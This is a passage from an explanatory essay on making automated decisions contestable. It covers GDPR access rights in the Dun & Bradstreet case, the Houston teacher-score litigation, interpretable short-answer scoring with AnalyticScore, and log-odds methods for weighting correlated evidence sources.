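The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could test whether it had used that rule. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as a minimum requirement. It required an intelligible account of what the company had done but left open how CK herself could confirm that the account was true.

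Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more. The court held that a company that withholds information as a trade secret, or because it contains other people's data, must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not permit Austria's general rule excluding access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge can therefore check an explanation that the applicant cannot, but may need an expert's help, as the Vienna court did to work out what CK should receive.

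Teachers in the Houston Independent School District in Texas faced the same obstacle. The district evaluated them partly with a value-added model, which estimates a teacher's effect from the growth in her students' test scores. The district could end a teacher's contract over low value-added scores. SAS Institute, which supplied the model, treated its workings as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores, and the teachers could not recompute them.

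In 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but allowed one to go to trial, that the district had denied them due process, meaning a fair procedure. A typing error in the data or a bug in the code could lead to a teacher losing her job, and she would have no way to find it. Correcting one score could also change other teachers' scores, because the model calculated them together. If the secrecy of SAS's code made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy would be to stop using the scores for decisions about teachers' jobs. The judge did not suggest that SAS would have to publish the code. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

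The teachers were asking for replay, which a good provenance record can provide. A teacher who recomputed her score would learn whether it was calculated correctly, but not whether it measured her teaching.

### Are logs and reasons enough?

Arguably, logs and stated reasons are enough for accountability. Judges and officials also give reasons, and nobody proves that those reasons caused their decisions. An appeal court asks whether the stated reason is lawful and fits the evidence, and it can overturn the decision if it isn't or doesn't. Logs let a regulator check which version of the system ran and when. On this view, an organisation is accountable for the reasons it gives, and what happened inside the software matters no more than what went through an official's mind.

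CK's case is a good reply to this. Dun & Bradstreet's account said her credit was very good, so it gave her nothing to dispute, and it left out the profile that led to the refusal. Similarly, if the invented hiring system that favoured golfers rejects a candidate and gives the reason as "insufficient Spanish", she may spend a year on a language course, apply again and be rejected again. Her appeal would be about Spanish, and an honest reviewer could reject it without learning that the system favoured golfers. The Vienna court worried that if nobody could check the information, any company could supply false information and the right of access would be meaningless.

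A company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months would have deleted them years before CK's case was over. An Austrian court first ruled in her favour in October 2019, and the Court of Justice gave its answer in February 2025.

Some people can contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. In Texas, for example, a school can ask for a person to rescore a student's essay. This kind of remedy works if a person can judge the same evidence unaided. Rescoring corrects that student's grade but doesn't fix the scoring engine, and it doesn't help students whose schools did not ask for it. The Houston teachers had no such remedy, because nobody can work out a value-added score just by looking at a class's test results.

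The reply therefore seems right wherever the appeal depends on the stated reason. The GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it, and American credit law both support it by requiring companies to give the real reason, but they don't require proof. None of the provisions described here obliges a company to run its system again without a document and report what changed. The Court of Justice came closest when it suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but a company could base that statement on an approximate method applied after the decision. A lender that adds up points from a table can show an applicant the arithmetic, but one that uses a neural network would need experiments to support the reason it gives, and the law lets the lender choose those experiments.

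## How can a score be built from visible weights?

A lender's points table is an additive scoring model. It adds up the points for each piece of evidence, and the system compares the total with a cut-off. The rule for the application with a payslip (P), an employer's letter (L) and a bank statement (B) was "(P or L) and B". A points table can express this rule if the payslip is worth 1 point, the letter 1 and the bank statement 2, and approval requires at least 3. The bank statement with either proof of income reaches 3, the payslip and the letter together reach only 2, and all three documents reach 4.

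These points are built-in weights because the system adds them up to reach its decision. The applicant can check the sum by hand. But an item can add to the sum without changing the decision. Without the payslip's 1 point, the file would still have 3 and pass. A lender could also give 2, 2 and 3 points with a cut-off of 5 and make the same decision on every possible file, although the payslip would then supply two sevenths of the full file's points instead of a quarter. The weights therefore describe only how one particular system calculates its decisions.

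Points are easy to use when the evidence consists of separate items that are either present or absent. An exam answer is a few sentences of prose, so something has to turn it into items before anyone can add up the points.

### From sentences to a sum

Kim and colleagues' short-answer scoring system, AnalyticScore, builds a score from visible weights in three phases. In one question they use, students explain, from an article, how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons.

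The first phase produces a checklist. A language model reads 1,000 student answers to the question and lists 15 short statements that are common among them and help to tell them apart. Each statement must contain a single idea, so the model must split "A, because B" into A and B. It doesn't have the scores at this stage, and the statements don't have to be correct, so the list can include common mistakes. Kim and colleagues limit the list to 15 because a person could not realistically check a very long one. If people mark a question in two parts, the model lists 15 statements for each part.

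In the second phase, a language model compares each answer with each statement and chooses one of three labels. The label is *direct* if the answer paraphrases the whole statement, *partial* if it paraphrases only the main parts, and *absent* otherwise, even if the answer might imply the statement. The model can give different labels on different tries, so the system accepts the first label to come up three times.

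The third phase uses ordinal logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting ranked categories. From answers that people have already scored, it learns a weight for each label of each statement, and a set of thresholds. For a new answer r and statements c₁ to cₖ, the system computes

η = w₁(f(r, c₁)) + w₂(f(r, c₂)) + … + wₖ(f(r, cₖ))

Here f(r, cᵢ) is the label for statement i, and wᵢ is the weight of that label. The answer gets score j if η is at least the threshold θⱼ and below the next one, θⱼ₊₁.

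A 15-item checklist has 45 weights if each item has one for a direct match, one for a partial match and one for absence. A partial match need not be worth half a direct one. Because absence has its own weight, part of a student's score can come from something she left out, and that part can't be traced to any sentence in her answer.

An invented answer to the panda question, scored on just three statements, shows the arithmetic:

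| Statement | Label | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas and koalas are specialists | direct | +1.8 |
| Pythons are generalists | partial | +0.6 |
| Koalas are bears | direct | −0.4 |
| **Sum** | | **2.0** |

Suppose the thresholds for scores 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 1.7 and 3.0. The sum of 2.0 lies between 1.7 and 3.0, so the student gets 2. An inspector then reads the answer, finds nothing in it about pythons being generalists, and corrects the second label from partial to absent, which has a weight of −0.2. The sum falls to 1.2, which lowers the score to 1. The inspector didn't need to run the language model again, and anyone can check the new result.

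The same correction would have lowered another student's sum from 2.6 to 1.8 without changing her score. Both students' records would contain a wrong label, but only the first student's score would be wrong.

The size of a single term can also mislead, because it depends on the designer's choice of baseline. If the designer added 1 to all three weights for the python statement and 1 to every threshold, every student would get the same score, but a partial match would show as +1.6 instead of +0.6. The differences between labels would stay the same, so the figure to give a student is the 0.8 that a partial match adds over no match. American lenders face a similar choice of baseline when they name the main reasons for a refusal.

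### Four principles and the trouble with importance values

Kim and colleagues designed AnalyticScore around four principles, which they derived from the needs of students, test developers and people who rely on test results:

- **Faithful:** the explanation accurately reflects the calculation that produced the score.
- **Grounded:** the features that the model starts from are elements of the student's work and the task that a person can identify and understand.
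- **Traceable:** each part of the model performs a single clear step of reasoning on clear inputs.
- **Interchangeable:** a person can take over any of these steps and pass the result on to the next.

A language model's written justification of a score fails the first principle. Some systems convert the student's answer and a reference text into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Kim and colleagues argue that this weakens grounding, because a person could not clearly explain what a similarity of 0.83 means.

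Kim and colleagues also reject importance values, which many researchers offer as explanations of automated scores. An importance value is a number meant to show how much a word or feature mattered to the result. Kim and colleagues say that importance values, highlighted words and confidence figures are not grounded, traceable or interchangeable, as they define those terms.

Suppose an opaque model awards 2 marks to an answer, and a separate tool assigns the word "bamboo" an importance of 0.3. An inspector can't tell from that number whether the model took "bamboo" as evidence that pandas are specialists or just associated the word with good answers. An inspector who thinks 0.3 is too much also can't replace it with 0.1 and get a corrected score, because the score wasn't computed from that number. Both problems would remain even if the value were perfectly faithful to the model. Whether methods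 such as SHAP produce faithful values is a separate question.

A sum of named terms can have the same weakness if it didn't produce the decision. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) proposes a way to grade items such as research papers. A language model picks the better of two papers and gives its reasons. A statistical model then uses these choices and reasons to estimate each paper's scores on features such as rigour and novelty, which add up to an overall judgement. The scores would be built-in weights if a journal ranked papers by their sum, but a post-hoc explanation if it followed the language model's choices and printed the sum as the reason.

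### What visible weights cost in accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on ASAP-SAS, a public collection of American schoolchildren's answers to ten science and reading questions. Two people had scored each answer on a scale of three or four points. The test set contained about 5,200 answers not used in training.

The usual measure of success is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares two sets of scores for the same answers. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the formula:

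κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers to which one scorer gave i and the other gave j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two scorers assigned scores independently but used each score as often as they do now. N is the number of possible scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, one three-point disagreement counts as much as nine one-point disagreements. By convention, values above 0.70 count as substantial agreement and values above 0.80 as strong.

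These were the averages for selected systems:

| | All ten questions | Science | Reading (information) | Reading (literature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human scorers | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Best opaque model | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| AnalyticScore | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted with examples | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The best opaque model was a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1. Kim and colleagues trained it on the scored answers and gave it the marking rubric.

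For example, two scorers might grade the same 100 answers on a four-point scale, both giving each score 25 times and never differing by more than one point. They would reach 0.88 if they differed on 30 answers, 0.78 on 55, and 0.72 on 70. Real scores are less evenly spread, so the counts would change, but a gap of 0.06 is not trivial.

AnalyticScore's performance against the best opaque model varied by question. It did better on one science question, with 0.86 against 0.80, but fell 0.18 short on one of the reading questions. On average it beat GPT-4.1, even though it used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, for the labels. AnalyticScore had an advantage in that comparison because it learned its weights from more than 1,000 scored answers per question, while GPT-4.1 was given ten examples of each score.

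The result for one of the weaker baselines looks doubtful. Kim and colleagues ran AutoSAS, a 2019 system that predicts scores from features such as word overlap, and got 0.56, but *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) lists its published result on the same ten questions as 0.79. If the published figure is right, AutoSAS performs well above AnalyticScore, and visible weights lower the result by slightly more than 0.06. The best model that Sun and colleagues trained also reached 0.79, and their table includes a 2015 system that reached 0.78. None of these comparisons includes the strongest language models of late 2026.

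Forcing the scores into a sum probably causes part of the loss in performance. Sun and colleagues distinguish additive rubrics, which award points for each thing an answer gets right, from exclusive rubrics, which describe several levels from which the marker picks one. ASAP-SAS uses exclusive rubrics, so its markers were not adding up points. AnalyticScore's weights are therefore estimates of how the markers' judgements relate to the statements, and don't appear in any rubric.

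Some marking rules can't be written as a sum at all. One of the ten questions asks for a character trait and evidence for it from a story. Suppose that "brave" goes with a rescue and "generous" with a gift, and that an answer needs a matching pair for full marks. Measure each term by how much it adds compared with leaving the statement out, and let t be the amount needed for full marks. The matching pairs require

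brave + rescue ≥ t and generous + gift ≥ t

so the four terms together must come to at least 2t. But the mismatched pairs must fall short, which requires

brave + gift < t and generous + rescue < t

so the same four terms must come to less than 2t. No set of weights can do both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may miss the logic of complex questions. On the actual question, AnalyticScore scored 0.61 and the best opaque model 0.72, but human scorers reached 0.96, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

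In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) pooled 890 results from studies that used language models to score answers to the same ten questions. Agreement was lower in reading than in science, and the questions that people scored most consistently were not reliably easier for the models. This fits the results in the table, where literature is nearly the best subject for human scorers but the worst for every machine. Hardy recommends interpretable scoring with interchangeable parts, citing Kim and colleagues.

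Opaque models aren't always more accurate on longer texts. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that regression on measurable features of the writing, such as punctuation corrections, had errors similar to or smaller than those of language models. Linear regression was among the best methods, but so were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so their scores can't be read as a simple sum.

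### A prize for explanations

In 2023, the US Department of Education ran a competition to automate the scoring of ten maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks the achievement of American students over time. *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment* (Morris, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the two winning entries. On nine of the ten questions, its agreement with human scorers was within 0.05 quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of the agreement between two people. The competition also offered a secondary award to teams that could interpret their models in terms of the ability the questions tested and check them for bias, but no entry met the criteria.

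Mark Schneider and John Whitmer wrote about the results for the department's research institute, in an article that Sobieski (2023) reposted to a mailing list. They said that none of the winning teams had satisfactorily explained its model's predictions. They also wondered whether people could describe their own decisions as transparently as the competition required language models to.

The Institute of Education Sciences' official summary, *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023), can give a different impression. It says that judges tested an entry's accuracy only if its technical report first met requirements for transparency and fairness. The department screened entries similarly in a 2021 competition on reading questions. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), 3 of the 15 completed entries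 failed at that stage. The maths reports described the teams' methods, but a team can describe its method fully and still be unable to say why one student got a 2.

The entry by Morris and colleagues used two kinds of model, and scores from one are much easier to trace than scores from the other. For most questions, a logistic regression based on word counts picked out weak answers and gave them the lowest score. It added up weights for the words in an answer, so anyone with the weights could repeat the sum. A neural network called DeBERTa scored the rest, and for most questions it also received what the student had entered in other parts of the question. The team's description doesn't show whether a DeBERTa score came from the student's explanation or from a box the student had filled in earlier.

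All but one of the entries used a language model, and the one that didn't was not accurate enough on any of the ten questions. AnalyticScore therefore uses a language model to read the answers and a sum to score them.

### Who checks the labels?

AnalyticScore gives a complete and exact explanation of how the labels produce the score, which anyone with the labels, weights and thresholds can recompute. A language model chooses the labels, and the record doesn't show how.

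The prompt asks the model to explain each label in up to 100 words. Kim and colleagues discard these explanations because they regard a model's written reasoning as a way to get better labels, not as an account of its computation. The record therefore contains the answer, the statement and the word "partial", but it does not identify the sentence that led to the label. To find that sentence, someone would have to run a removal test on each sentence of the answer.

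The system is still traceable by Kim and colleagues' definition, because labelling is a single step with clear inputs and a clear output. Their definition doesn't require a person to understand everything that happens inside a step. This standard is reasonable for checking whether a score is justified, since an inspector can compare each label with the student's answer, but it is not enough for a student who wants to know which of her sentences led to a wrong label.

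Checking labels is useful only if people agree on the right label. Kim and colleagues asked seven people with advanced academic training, including two of the study's authors, to label 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of three subject areas. The annotators had not seen the model's labels. They agreed moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.67 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

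The study then compared each model's labels with the majority vote. A small version of Llama, trained to imitate a larger model's labels, reached a QWK of 0.90 in science, 0.72 in informational reading and 0.81 in literature. GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the labels for the overall score of 0.72, did about as well in the first two areas but reached only about 0.53 in literature. The confidence intervals, mostly no wider than 0.01, look far too narrow for a sample of only fifty pairs.

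The models were least accurate at labelling partial matches. For each label, Kim and colleagues calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the cases that people gave that label and seldom uses it elsewhere. The score was around 0.9 or higher for "absent" but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 for "partial", depending on the model and the subject. In science, GPT-4.1-mini labelled 13% of pairs "partial", while people labelled only 4% that way. The invented panda answer lost a mark because of this kind of label, and two careful inspectors might well have disagreed about it.

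Human checking is also slow. The annotators took two and a half to three and a half hours for 150 pairs, or at least a minute each. At that rate, checking all 15 labels for one answer would take a quarter of an hour, though someone reading only one answer would be faster. That is practical for an appeal but not for every answer in a state exam. Kim and colleagues did not test how often inspectors find wrong labels, so nobody knows how much of the lost accuracy correcting them would recover.

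Visible labels make some errors easier to notice. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, changing only one word of the prompt, the student's description, from "White" to "Black". The score fell from 1 to 0 out of 2. The feedback listed many of the same mistakes both times, but "several" spelling and grammar errors became "numerous" ones. Because each prompt got only one reply, chance could explain the difference, and the feedback doesn't show whether it does.

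In AnalyticScore, a detail like this could change the score only by changing at least one label. An inspector who compared the labels with and without the detail would see which statements the model had labeled differently and could correct those labels against the text. The labels could still reflect something their names don't mention, such as how fluent the writing is, and the comparison wouldn't reveal this if they did so consistently.

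## How should evidence from several sources be added up?

A lender can publish its points table and add up every file correctly, yet still give a document far too many points. AnalyticScore learned its weights from human-scored answers, but systems that combine several documents often use points chosen by hand. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much each document should count. The calculation requires an estimate of how often each kind of document is misleading, and it goes wrong if two documents share an origin and nobody has recorded this.

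### Weight of evidence

The statistician Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, credits the method to Alan Turing, who used it in 1941 to break ciphers. One asks how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true, and how probable if it were false. The first number divided by the second is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim. The logarithm of this factor is the weight of evidence. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition,

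final log-odds = initial log-odds + weight of evidence

In one of Good's examples, a die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other number has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so it multiplies the odds by 4/5. Two sixes in three throws multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2. Two sixes in twenty throws multiply them by 2 × 2 × 0.8¹⁸, which is about 0.07. Someone who counted only the sixes would treat these two results as equal evidence.

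*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) proposes using weights of evidence to explain a model's predictions. It argues that the units are fairly easy to understand because the confidence people express tends to be proportional to log-odds.

### One source at a time

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, applies this arithmetic to language models that draw a conclusion from many documents. Developers usually put all the documents into one prompt, which leaves no record of what each one contributed. Wu separates reading from combining. A model reads one source at a time and returns an *evidence tuple* with four fields:

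- **Hypothesis:** the claim that the model finds in the source, or "insufficient evidence"
- **Reliability class:** how far to trust this reading
- **Rationale:** the reason for the reading
- **Provenance:** the source it came from

A fixed rule then combines the tuples and may return no conclusion. Wu doesn't ask the model how confident it is, because self-reported confidence is poorly calibrated. The reliability class depends on things anyone can check, such as the length of the source and whether the model gave a rationale grounded in it.

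A source *asserts* a claim if the model finds the claim in it, and is *silent* otherwise. Let α be the probability that a source asserts a claim that is true, and β the probability that it asserts one that is false. An assertion multiplies the odds by α/β, and a silence multiplies them by (1 − α)/(1 − β). If the sources err independently, their factors multiply, so their logarithms add. For n sources, of which k assert the claim,

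final log-odds = initial log-odds + k ln(α/β) + (n − k) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

In Wu's example, α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the claim has a probability of 0.2 before anyone reads a source. The initial log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Each assertion adds ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50, and each silence adds ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08.

Suppose these figures apply to the applicant with the payslip, the employer's letter and the bank statement, and the claim is that she has a steady income. The payslip and the letter both state this. The bank statement shows savings but no regular salary, so it neither states nor denies the claim. Under the rule "(P or L) and B", the lender would approve her, but the probability that her income is steady is only 0.39. If the lender also reads a tax return, a pension record and a credit report, and none of them states or denies the claim, the probability falls to about 0.001.

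| Sources read | Assertions | Silences | Final log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × 1.50 | 1 × −2.08 | −0.46 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 2 × 1.50 | 4 × −2.08 | −6.70 | 0.001 |

A vote count gives 2 in both cases, and a trace that listed only the asserting sources would name the payslip and the letter in both. In the second case, those two documents raised the log-odds by 3.01, while the four silent ones lowered them by 8.32. An applicant who saw only the first two would not know why the lender doubted her income. A complete trace must also include the initial −1.39, which comes from other people's cases, not from her documents.

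Wu calls the fault in the vote *count-scale drift*. A rule that accepts any claim with two assertions requires less evidence as the number of sources grows, because it ignores the silences. In this example, the evidence required falls by 2.08 in log-odds with each extra source. If the model asserted 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, it would fall by almost 3, because silence from a more reliable model is stronger evidence against a claim. The remedy is to apply the cut-off to the claim's probability instead of the number of assertions.

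The drift hardly matters if every case has about the same number of sources, but in Wu's data the number ranges from 1 to 25. Wu predicts that the vote's assertions will be correct less often in cases with many sources, after adjusting for how common each label is in those cases, but has not yet tested this.

### Weights in the wrong proportion

Hand-set points cause another problem when some sources are more reliable than others. Wu gives three reliability classes with made-up error rates, and points of the kind that real systems use:

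| Class | Asserts a true claim | Asserts a false claim | Assertion adds | Silence adds | Hand-set points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 35% | 0.45 | −0.37 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 75% | 25% | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 95% | 5% | 2.94 | −2.94 | 1.0 |

Adding up points can lead the system to accept an improbable claim and reject a probable one, even when no weaker class of source gets more points than a stronger one. Suppose a file has four weak sources and three medium ones, the claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and the cut-off is 1.0. If the four weak sources assert the claim and the medium ones don't mention it, the points come to 1.2 and the system accepts the claim, although its probability is 0.18. If the three medium sources assert it and the weak ones don't mention it, the points come to only 0.9 and the system doesn't accept it, although its probability is 0.86. Changing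 the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off that accepts the claim in the second case also accepts it in the first.

Wu proves that points order such files correctly only if the points are proportional to the difference between what an assertion adds and what a silence adds. For these classes the differences are 0.82, 2.20 and 5.89. Weighting sources by their accuracy doesn't order the files correctly either. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes such a rule, which gives a source the weight ln(π/(1 − π)) if it picks the right one of two answers with probability π. A source that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second.

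The simplest way to estimate the error rates is to compare each class of reading with cases whose answers are known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the rates without known answers, using patient records as an example. Their method alternates between estimating the true answers from the observers' reports and estimating each observer's error rates from those answers, until the estimates converge.

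*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop for sources that a language model reads separately. Every source starts with the same weight. The system takes a vote among the sources on a set of test questions, scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, adjusts the weights and votes again. In the paper's experiments, where some sources contained planted falsehoods, this worked better than equal votes. But because the method treats the winning answer as true, a group of sources that all repeat one error can win the vote and be scored as reliable.

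### Two documents from one origin

Suppose the lender has read only the payslip and the letter, with the same error rates as before. One assertion raises the probability of a steady income from 0.2 to 0.53, and two independent assertions raise it to 0.84. Now suppose the employer's payroll software produced both documents from the same record. If the record is wrong, both documents are wrong, so the letter adds nothing to the payslip and the probability should stay at 0.53. The documents look the same in either case, so the lender needs their provenance to calculate the probability, as well as to record how it did so.

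Most documents with a common origin fall somewhere between copies and independent reports. Wu suggests grouping them and multiplying the group's total by

κ = 1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where m is the number of documents in the group and ρ is the correlation between their assertions once the truth of the claim is fixed. With ρ = 0 the payslip and the letter count in full, and with ρ = 1 they count as one document. With ρ = 0.5 each counts for two thirds, and the probability is 0.65.

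Wu describes the formula as a rule of thumb that is exact only at the two ends. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for an artificial world in which each report is right 65% of the time. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one origin are worth, in units of one independent report:

| Correlation | Exact worth | Worth by the formula |
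|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives slightly too much credit in the middle but is much closer than counting all three in full. Counting each origin once, a common remedy, gives too little credit unless the reports are pure copies. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol exactly how the reports arose, both models gave almost perfect probabilities. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each origin. When the reports were independent, both models followed the instruction and their probabilities were typically off by about 0.21.

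Copying is common in real files. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes came from earlier notes. A diagnosis that appears in six notes may therefore come from a single entry by one doctor. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales linked 18.9% of 200,000 sampled news articles to a near-copy from another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication.

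Software can often find word-for-word copies. Metales and colleagues' text matcher linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Shared mistakes can also reveal copying, since independent sources seldom make the same ones. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this clue disappears when sources copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share.

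In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove that if the same set of texts could have come from one origin or from several, no method that looks only at the texts can always tell which. Somebody must therefore specify which texts share an origin. They gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence, either as one record or as four. Wrongly splitting one source into four raised the models' preference for the answer that source supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging four sources into one lowered the preference by 9 to 32 points.

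### Can the model do the weighting itself?

Shao and colleagues found that the best recent models can allow for all this without a formula when they are given every error rate and correlation. Real files don't come with those numbers, and models vary widely in how they respond to ordinary descriptions of where evidence came from.

Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's small model phi4 accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three were reprints of a single story reduced this only to 82%. The same note reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero.

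A model can also identify the better source without giving it more weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) showed 13 models two conflicting sources with different track records. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the source with the better record at least 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the records, Sol's choices reversed completely and Qwen's didn't shift at all. But Sol's choices moved by less than one percentage point when the independence of the evidence changed, compared with 70 points for the older GPT-5.4. A fixed rule at least lets an outsider see how much weight track record and independence each received.

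Asking several models to read each document doesn't provide much independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes when they judge the same pairs of answers, and applied the same discount formula. Five open models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges, counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI counted as only 1.4 because they shared more of their mistakes, though they made fewer.

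Weighting votes more cleverly recovers little of the accuracy lost when judges share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel of nine models with nine imaginary judges that had the same error rates but voted independently. On the main test, the real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate. Across all the tests, weighting votes by accuracy and using Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap.

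### When the sum is exact

The log-odds sum gives the true probability only if the error rates are right and the sources err independently once the truth of the claim is fixed. The result is sensitive to these rates. If sources assert false claims 40% of the time instead of 20%, two assertions and one silence give a probability of 0.17, not 0.39. Independence holds for two honest witnesses who agree because they both saw the same event, but not for two who read the same newspaper.

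Missing information must also count as evidence when the model has checked a source for it. The bank statement counts against a steady income because the model looked there for a salary and found none. A document that the system never retrieved should add nothing, which limits how far the argument about drift applies to systems that retrieve a few passages from a large collection.

The opposite problem arises when negative findings are missing. Medical researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so a system that searches the literature retrieves too many positive reports. In simulations of a treatment with no effect, *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) found that counting votes produced false positives more often as the system read more reports. When the reading step also overlooked negative findings, the false-positive rate approached 100% after twenty reports. The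 log-odds sum would go wrong in the same way unless its β were high enough to reflect this bias.

Wu also assumes that the reliability class does not depend on whether the claim is true. This assumption is probably false in Wu's system, because a model is more likely to produce a grounded rationale when a real reason exists.

### What separate reading costs

A model that reads one document at a time can't compare it with the others. If the letter gives June as the applicant's start date but the payslip is dated March, each document is convincing alone, and only a reader with both would notice the conflict. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* To find the second-smallest number in a long list, a system that splits the list must find the two smallest numbers in each part, because keeping only the second-smallest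 from each could lose the answer. They found that splitting works well when the parts have little to do with one another, and that on very long inputs it can let a weaker model beat a stronger one that reads everything at once. Wu recommends a single prompt when the sources are few, similar and uncontested.

Wu tested separate reading on a working system at the software company Atlassian that reads transcripts of recorded conversations about business deals and decides why each deal ended as it did. Wu derived the log-odds rule but has not deployed it. The system instead uses point values and a threshold that Wu set by hand. A conversation that is long enough adds 1 point to a reason if the model gives a grounded rationale and 0.3 if it doesn't. Short conversations add nothing, except 0.3 to the reason that the other side stopped responding. The system reports a reason that reaches 1 point,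 so one long conversation with a grounded rationale is enough, even if many others support different reasons.

The test compared ways of reading while keeping the vote the same. Precision is the share of reported reasons that were correct, and recall is the share of correct reasons that the system reported. The F1 score combines the two for each deal and is then averaged over deals.

| How the model read the conversations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
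|---|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 0.645 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Separately, with no context | 0.806 | 0.418 | 0.520 |
| Separately, with earlier and later context | 0.816 | 0.439 | 0.534 |
| Separately, with earlier context | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.587 |
| Separately, with earlier context and a default reason | 0.772 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

Separate reading produced fewer false claims but missed more of the true reasons, and its best version tied with the single prompt on F1. The test covered 33 deals, so a difference of 0.05 is about two deals, and Wu does not treat the ranking as established. Wu also excluded every deal where the correct answer was that nobody could tell, so the test can't show whether the system returns no conclusion when it should.

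Among the versions that read conversations separately, the one with the highest recall is also the hardest to trace. Its default is the most common reason among earlier deals with a similar number of conversations, so a reason added by default has no source in the case. Even without the default, the provenance field is less precise than it looks. The model reads each conversation together with the two before it and summaries of older ones, so a reason the system attributes to the fifth conversation may have come from the fourth.

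## How can one test whether a source mattered?

Testing whether a source affected a neural network's decision usually requires rerunning the system on a changed set of sources. A *necessity* test removes one source and checks whether the decision changes, while a *sufficiency* test keeps only that source and checks whether the decision stays the same.

The application with a payslip (P), an employer's letter (L) and a bank statement (B) is small enough to test by hand. The rule was "(P or L) and B", and the system approved the full file.

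| Document | Decision without it | Decision with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip | approve | refuse |
| Letter | approve | refuse |
| Bank statement | refuse | refuse |

Only the bank statement mattered under the removal test, and no single document was enough under the sufficiency test. The minimal sufficient sets, {P, B} and {L, B}, explain both results because the bank statement is the only document in both sets and each set contains two documents.

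To reverse the approval, a tester has to remove at least one document from every sufficient set. This holds for any rule under which an extra document never turns an approval into a refusal. Removing B reverses the approval, and so does removing P and L together, but removing P or L alone doesn't. Someone who removes only one document at a time will therefore miss that proof of income mattered, and the applicant would be told that neither income document made a difference, although the system would have refused her if both were missing.

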